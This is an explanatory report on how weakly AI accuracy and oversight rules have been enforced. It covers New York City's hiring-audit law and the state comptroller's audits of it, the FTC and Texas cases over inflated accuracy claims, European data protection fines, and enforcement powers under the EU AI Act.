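Nobody can enforce the AI Act's accuracy and oversight duties before December 2027. Without checks, a provider or an office can save money by cutting corners on testing and review. The best evidence of what might happen after that date comes from New York City, which has required yearly audits of hiring software since July 2023 but hardly enforced the requirement for the first two years. Regulators have taken more action under older laws on misleading claims and data protection, though few of those cases involved a measured error rate.

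### What New York City's hiring law requires

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) forbids employers to screen candidates for jobs or promotions with an automated tool unless an independent auditor has examined the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit on its website and tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

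Under New York City's AI hiring law, candidates may request another selection process. But *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of how employers responded to the law, points out that employers needn't offer one unless some other law requires it, for instance because of a disability. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) makes the law sound stronger than it is by describing a right to "opt out" of the tool.

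For a tool that selects candidates, the auditor calculates two figures for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two:

selection rate = candidates selected / candidates who applied

impact ratio = the group's selection rate / the highest selection rate of any group

In an example from the city's rules, a tool selects 667 of 1,390 men (48%) and 555 of 1,181 women (47%), so the impact ratio for women is 0.98. If the tool gives scores instead, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median.

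None of these figures measures accuracy. The auditor doesn't have to check whether the selected candidates would do the job better than the rejected ones. A tool that picked people at random would normally do very well in the audit, because it would select about the same share of every large group. One comment in the City of New York's *Public Comments Proposed Rules Related to Automated Employment Decision Tools* argued that a bias audit must also consider whether the scores are valid.

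In the benefits example, the system flags 262 of the 1,000 applicants who use an interpreter and lets 738 through (74%). It lets through 8,592 of the other 9,000 (95%), so the same calculation gives an impact ratio of 0.77. The audit would detect this unequal treatment but not that 73% of the flags are wrong, and it would give a perfect ratio of 1.00 to the useless system that flags nobody.

Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio either. US employment regulators have a rule of thumb, the *four-fifths rule*, that a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool without breaking Local Law 144, although it might face a claim under discrimination law.

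### What employers published

An employer decides for itself whether the law applies. Under the city's rules, a tool counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. The law therefore doesn't cover an employer that gives the tool's score 40% of the weight and an interview 60%. If the employer swaps those weights, it needs an audit, but a job applicant can't see which weights it used.

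For *Null Compliance*, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers in the autumn of 2023, spending up to half an hour on each. The students and researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates, and 11 employers had published both.

These numbers look terrible, but the study doesn't treat the other employers as lawbreakers. An employer with no audit on its website might not use such a tool, might have decided that its tool is out of scope, or might have hidden the report where the students didn't look. The study's title refers to this uncertainty. When the researchers wrote to employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law didn't apply to them. (The sample came mostly from employers that hire Cornell graduates, so other kinds of employer may behave differently.)

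The published audits were also suspiciously favourable. Only 9 of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, although auditors told researchers in a companion study that many tools on the market do worse. Some auditors said clients had paid for an audit and then decided not to post it. A lawyer might well advise this, since the maximum penalty for breaking Local Law 144 is about $547,500 a year and a discrimination case could cost far more.

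The later *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) collected 116 audits published up to November 2024 and found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of them. This conflicts less than it seems to with the small share of low ratios in *Null Compliance*, which counted individual ratios rather than audits. One audit can contain many ratios, so a small share of low ones can be spread across a large share of audits.

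Gerchick and colleagues found that many of the audits were poor even on their own terms:

- In 54% of them, at least one impact ratio was above 1, which the city's definition makes impossible.
- In 83%, the race or sex of some applicants was missing.
- In 86%, the researchers could not find the date when the employer started using the tool, which the law requires employers to publish.
- About 16% of the audit reports relied on "test data" instead of real applicants, and in some cases the auditor had generated the scores at random.

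The missing data could change the results considerably. For example, a tool that selects 50% of white applicants and 180 of 400 Black applicants (45%) has a ratio of 0.90. If another 100 applicants didn't state their race, and all of them were Black and rejected, the true rate for Black applicants would be 180 / 500 = 36% and the ratio 0.72. Gerchick and colleagues applied this worst-case calculation to the real audits and found that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. The worst case is unlikely, and when they assumed that the missing applicants resembled the known ones, the share fell to 28%.

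According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), the rules leave open how the auditor gets access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. So two honest auditors could examine the same tool and publish quite different figures.

### What the state auditors found

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law. In a December 2025 audit covering July 2023 to June 2025, the New York State Comptroller called DCWP's enforcement "ineffective".

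DCWP relied mainly on complaints and received very few. The auditors tested the system by phoning the city's 311 hotline with complaints about hiring tools, and operators misrouted 75% of the calls, so they never reached DCWP. In one case, the operator told the caller to complain to the employer, according to Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. (Their firm, DCI, carries out these bias audits, so stricter enforcement would be good for its business.)

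DCWP had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The state auditors reviewed the same material and found at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and how companies posted the results. A company could have more than one violation, so the number of companies involved may be smaller. Even so, differences of opinion are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

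The department had a formal workbook for such reviews but didn't use it. It had also arranged for technical help from the city's Office of Technology and Innovation but didn't consistently ask for it, even though it admitted that its own staff had limited technical skills, as Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) explains.

DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had led it to depend on complaints. The resource explanation is fair, but the claim about evidence is weak because few complaints could reach the department, and all 32 companies came from researchers' lists of employers that had already published an audit. Neither source could reveal an employer that used a tool and published nothing.

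*Null Compliance* attributes this to the law, which it says gives DCWP no power to investigate without a complaint. According to Timko and Schmidt, however, the state auditors found that the law allows proactive enforcement and that DCWP rarely used it.

The department agreed to adopt 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to train staff, track complaints, check whether employers renew their audits each year, and ask for demonstrations of the tools. But it declined to research why so few people complain, to set up a process for finding violations that no one has complained about, or to investigate all of the 17 potential violations the auditors found. Those refusals matter more than the promises, because the department would still mostly be checking employers that had come forward.

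The city's approach may be changing. Sam Levine, a former head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became DCWP's commissioner in early 2026. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department now has more money and staff and a new research and analytics division. Levine's AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026). WilmerHale tells companies to list their hiring tools, pricing models and chatbots.

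None of this changes what an audit has to measure. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) requires a study of how algorithmic and hiring tools affect employees, which could at least provide some evidence. Connecticut's new law on hiring tools, which takes effect in October 2027, is modeled on New York's but omits the compulsory audit. Employers will have to tell candidates about the tool, and courts may consider any bias tests the employers chose to run.

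### When the government is the user

The State Comptroller's office has also audited public bodies that use AI themselves. *DiNapoli Audit Warns of Gaps in AI Oversight* (Werner, 2025) reports that the office's April 2025 audit found New York State's agencies were largely left to regulate AI on their own. Only the motor vehicles department had a policy that required review, and it lacked specific procedures for enforcing it, according to *State audit warns of major gaps in oversight as AI spreads* (2025).

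State policy tells agencies to assess an AI system's risks, check its performance and, if its decisions affect the public, put a person in charge of it. But an opinion piece in Finger Lakes Daily News, written from the auditors' perspective, says the agencies have no specific procedures for testing accuracy. The person in charge may therefore have no error rate to work from.

New York Focus reports that the audit also described training as "non-existent". The state's technology office had updated its policy in March 2025 in response to the findings. Several agencies said they would adopt or consider the recommendations. The motor vehicles department disputed some findings but agreed to make the changes.

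A 2023 state audit criticised New York City agencies' "ad hoc" approach to AI and made three recommendations. In an August 2026 follow-up report, the auditors found that the city had only partly carried out each one. The unfinished work included procedures for monitoring accuracy and bias, according to Smart Cities Dive.

Much of the city's system depends on agencies' goodwill. City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) explains that agencies report their own AI tools and that some risk assessments are voluntary. The city's technology office replied that its latest yearly report lists a record number of tools. The longer list is progress on knowing which tools exist, but it doesn't show whether they work. The city also had to create an Office of Algorithmic Accountability by June 2026 to evaluate the risks of agencies' tools and take complaints from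 the public. The city has budgeted six posts for the office, but by late August it had announced nothing about the office's work.

One city audit did look at wrong answers. The New York City Comptroller (2025), who is separate from the state comptroller, examined MyCity, an online portal for city services on which the city had spent more than $100 million. The audit found that a chatbot associated with the portal did not consistently give accurate or reliable information, and that weak oversight and testing had affected the platform's quality. The technology office, which is also supposed to help DCWP judge employers' audits, rejected every recommendation.

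### False accuracy claims

Regulators can act against false accuracy figures without an AI law, because consumer-protection law already forbids deceptive advertising. In April 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused Workado of advertising a detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. In independent tests on general text, the detector was right 53% of the time, barely better than chance. According to the FTC, the underlying model could classify academic writing but not the blog posts and web pages that customers were likely to check.

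The FTC's final order of August 2025 forbids Workado from making accuracy claims without reliable evidence. The company paid no fine, but it must keep that evidence, tell customers about the settlement and report on its compliance.

Texas used its consumer law against Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose software summarises patients' conditions for hospital staff. Pieces had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" below 0.001%, or fewer than one in 100,000. In September 2024 the state's attorney general announced a settlement, saying that the figures were probably inaccurate and might have misled hospitals. Texas published no measured rate for comparison. Pieces must now either explain what any such metric means and how it was calculated, or have an independent auditor confirm the metric. The company denied wrongdoing, maintained that it had reported its rate accurately, and paid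 no penalty.

To be 95% confident that its rate of severe errors is below one in 100,000, a company has to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe errors. At 15 minutes per summary, this would take one person working full time nearly forty years. The company can use software to do the checking, but then it also has to show that the software recognises severe errors.

These cases didn't require regulators to decide what accuracy is "appropriate", which is the hardest question under the AI Act. The FTC could act against Workado because the company had named an accuracy figure for its text detector and couldn't support it. Authorities could hold a provider to the accuracy statement in its instructions for use in the same way. If the software company declared a recall of 90%, give or take 4 points, and an authority measured 75% on a fair sample, the authority would have a strong case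 without any official minimum.

However, consumer law mostly reaches companies that make specific claims. If Workado had called its detector "highly accurate", the FTC would have found it much harder to prove the claim false. A claim that the benefits system is "94.9% accurate" would pass a test, because it is true.

### European data protection cases

European regulators and courts have enforced the duty to explain automated decisions for several years, sometimes with fines. In 2023 Berlin's data protection authority fined a bank €300,000 for refusing to tell a customer why its system had rejected his credit card application. The customer's high income and good credit record gave him reason to suspect a mistake. In 2025 Hamburg's authority fined another financial company €492,000 for failing to explain similar rejections.

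The EU's Court of Justice strengthened this duty in February 2025. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court held that she was entitled to an understandable explanation of how the check had used her data, and that a complicated formula would not be enough. If the credit agency considers the details a trade secret, it must show them to the authority or court, which decides how much she may see.

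Companies have got into trouble for token human review mainly when they tried to use it as a defence. After Uber lost the case about its drivers' accounts in 2023, an Amsterdam court found that the company still hadn't explained the decisions properly and ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties.

Accuracy itself comes up less often in enforcement cases. The clearest example is probably the case against Foodinho, a food delivery company in Italy that used algorithms to rate its riders and assign their work. In 2021 the Italian authority fined it €2.6 million, partly because it lacked adequate safeguards to ensure that the ratings were accurate and fair, and had no procedure for riders to get a person to intervene. In 2024 the authority fined it another €5 million for unlawfully processing the data of more than 35,000 riders.

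A Dutch case is closer to the benefits example. The tax administration used nationality as an indicator in a system that flagged childcare benefit applications as risky. AP fined it €2.75 million in 2021 for unlawful and discriminatory processing. AP could decide this without measuring recall or precision, because the administration should not have used nationality at all.

That is typical of data protection cases. An authority can tell that an explanation is missing or an input is unlawful by reading documents and asking questions, but it would have to reopen files to establish that a system wrongly flags 490 people a month. The fines therefore give the benefits office a good reason to explain its refusals but little reason to find out how many are wrong.

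### What authorities can do under the AI Act

The AI Act gives market surveillance authorities stronger powers to check accuracy. They can get a provider's technical documentation and its training and test data. They can also demand the source code if they need it to assess the system and other methods have not been enough. With this access, an authority could repeat the software company's test instead of relying on the report. If a system presents a risk, the authority can order the provider to correct, withdraw or recall it.

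The Act requires each member state to give its authorities enough money and enough permanent staff who understand AI, data and fundamental rights, but it sets no figures. Many member states missed the 2 August 2025 deadline for naming these authorities.

The countries that did name authorities chose differently. Spain set up a dedicated agency, AESIA, in 2023. Italy gave the main market surveillance role to its cybersecurity agency, and Ireland had divided the work among 15 existing bodies by September 2025. A division like Ireland's gives AI oversight to regulators who know banking or medicine, but each of them needs someone who can judge whether 139 test cases are enough to check a model's accuracy.

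Fines for breaching the accuracy and oversight duties can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, and fines for giving an authority incorrect or misleading information can reach €7.5 million or 1%. The limit is the higher amount for large companies and the lower amount for small ones. A software company with a turnover of €4 million would therefore risk at most €120,000 for breaking the accuracy rules, less than the €142,500 it would cost to label a full random test set with two readers. The company would probably worry more about a withdrawal order than about the fine.

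Each country decides whether its public bodies can be fined, so the benefits office may face no fine under the Act if its caseworkers approve flags without reading the files. Data protection law might still apply.

Until December 2027 the authorities can enforce only other parts of the Act, none of which lets them demand a recall figure for a benefits system. The bans have applied since February 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of turnover. Since August 2026 providers have had to make sure people know when they are talking to a chatbot, and the Commission has been able to fine makers of general-purpose models for breaking the rules on those models.

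### Why has enforcement been so weak?

Enforcement is probably weak mainly because organisations can decide for themselves whether a law covers them. This is why nobody can say how many New York employers broke Local Law 144. Most other laws have some version of this problem. For example, the AI Act exempts systems that pose no significant risk, and the provider first judges whether its system qualifies, though an authority can overrule that judgement.

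US federal agencies have similar freedom. The 2025 White House memorandum gave them until April 2026 to meet its requirements for "high-impact" AI or stop using it. But AI counts as high-impact only if its output is a principal basis for a decision with serious effects, and each agency decides whether that is the case. The agency's chief AI officer can also waive the requirements, provided the agency reports the waiver to the White House budget office. An agency could formally comply without meeting the requirements by deciding that its caseworkers' judgement, not the system's flag, is the principal basis for refusing a benefit.

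Relying on complaints weakens enforcement, because a rejected candidate seldom knows that a tool was involved, let alone that it made a mistake. The AI Act will help a little, since it requires deployers to tell people that they are subject to a high-risk system and lets anyone complain to a market surveillance authority. But a benefit applicant who complains that her refusal was unfair still has no way of knowing whether hundreds of others had the same experience that month.

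Regulators tend to blame weak enforcement on a lack of technical staff, but this is only partly convincing. DCWP had help available and didn't use it. The state auditors found their 17 potential violations in published documents, without needing to test any software. Checking accuracy is harder, but much of an audit of the benefits system would be reading files, which experienced caseworkers can do. An authority would need a statistician for the sampling and a budget for the reading.

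The EU postponed its rules because the standards were late, but New York's experience suggests that finished standards won't be enough to ensure compliance. The city's rules have contained exact formulas and worked examples since 2023. Auditors still published ratios that the formulas don't allow, and DCWP's review found almost nothing wrong.

Neither New York's law nor the AI Act sets a score that a system must reach. An employer can't fail a bias audit, so a regulator can punish it for missing paperwork but not for a bad result. A legal minimum would change that, though it would be hard to choose one that suits every use. Workado's case suggests that regulators could instead hold companies to the figures they declare.

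That approach gives companies a reason to declare as little as possible. Some New York employers have already reacted this way, if the auditors are right that they paid for audits and then kept them off their websites. Under the AI Act, an authority can test three figures if a provider publishes its system's recall, precision and results for applicants who use an interpreter, but only one if the provider publishes just raw accuracy, and the system would pass that test. Authorities could remove the advantage of declaring less by examining the vaguest statements first and treating a figure that is useless to deployers as a breach in itself.
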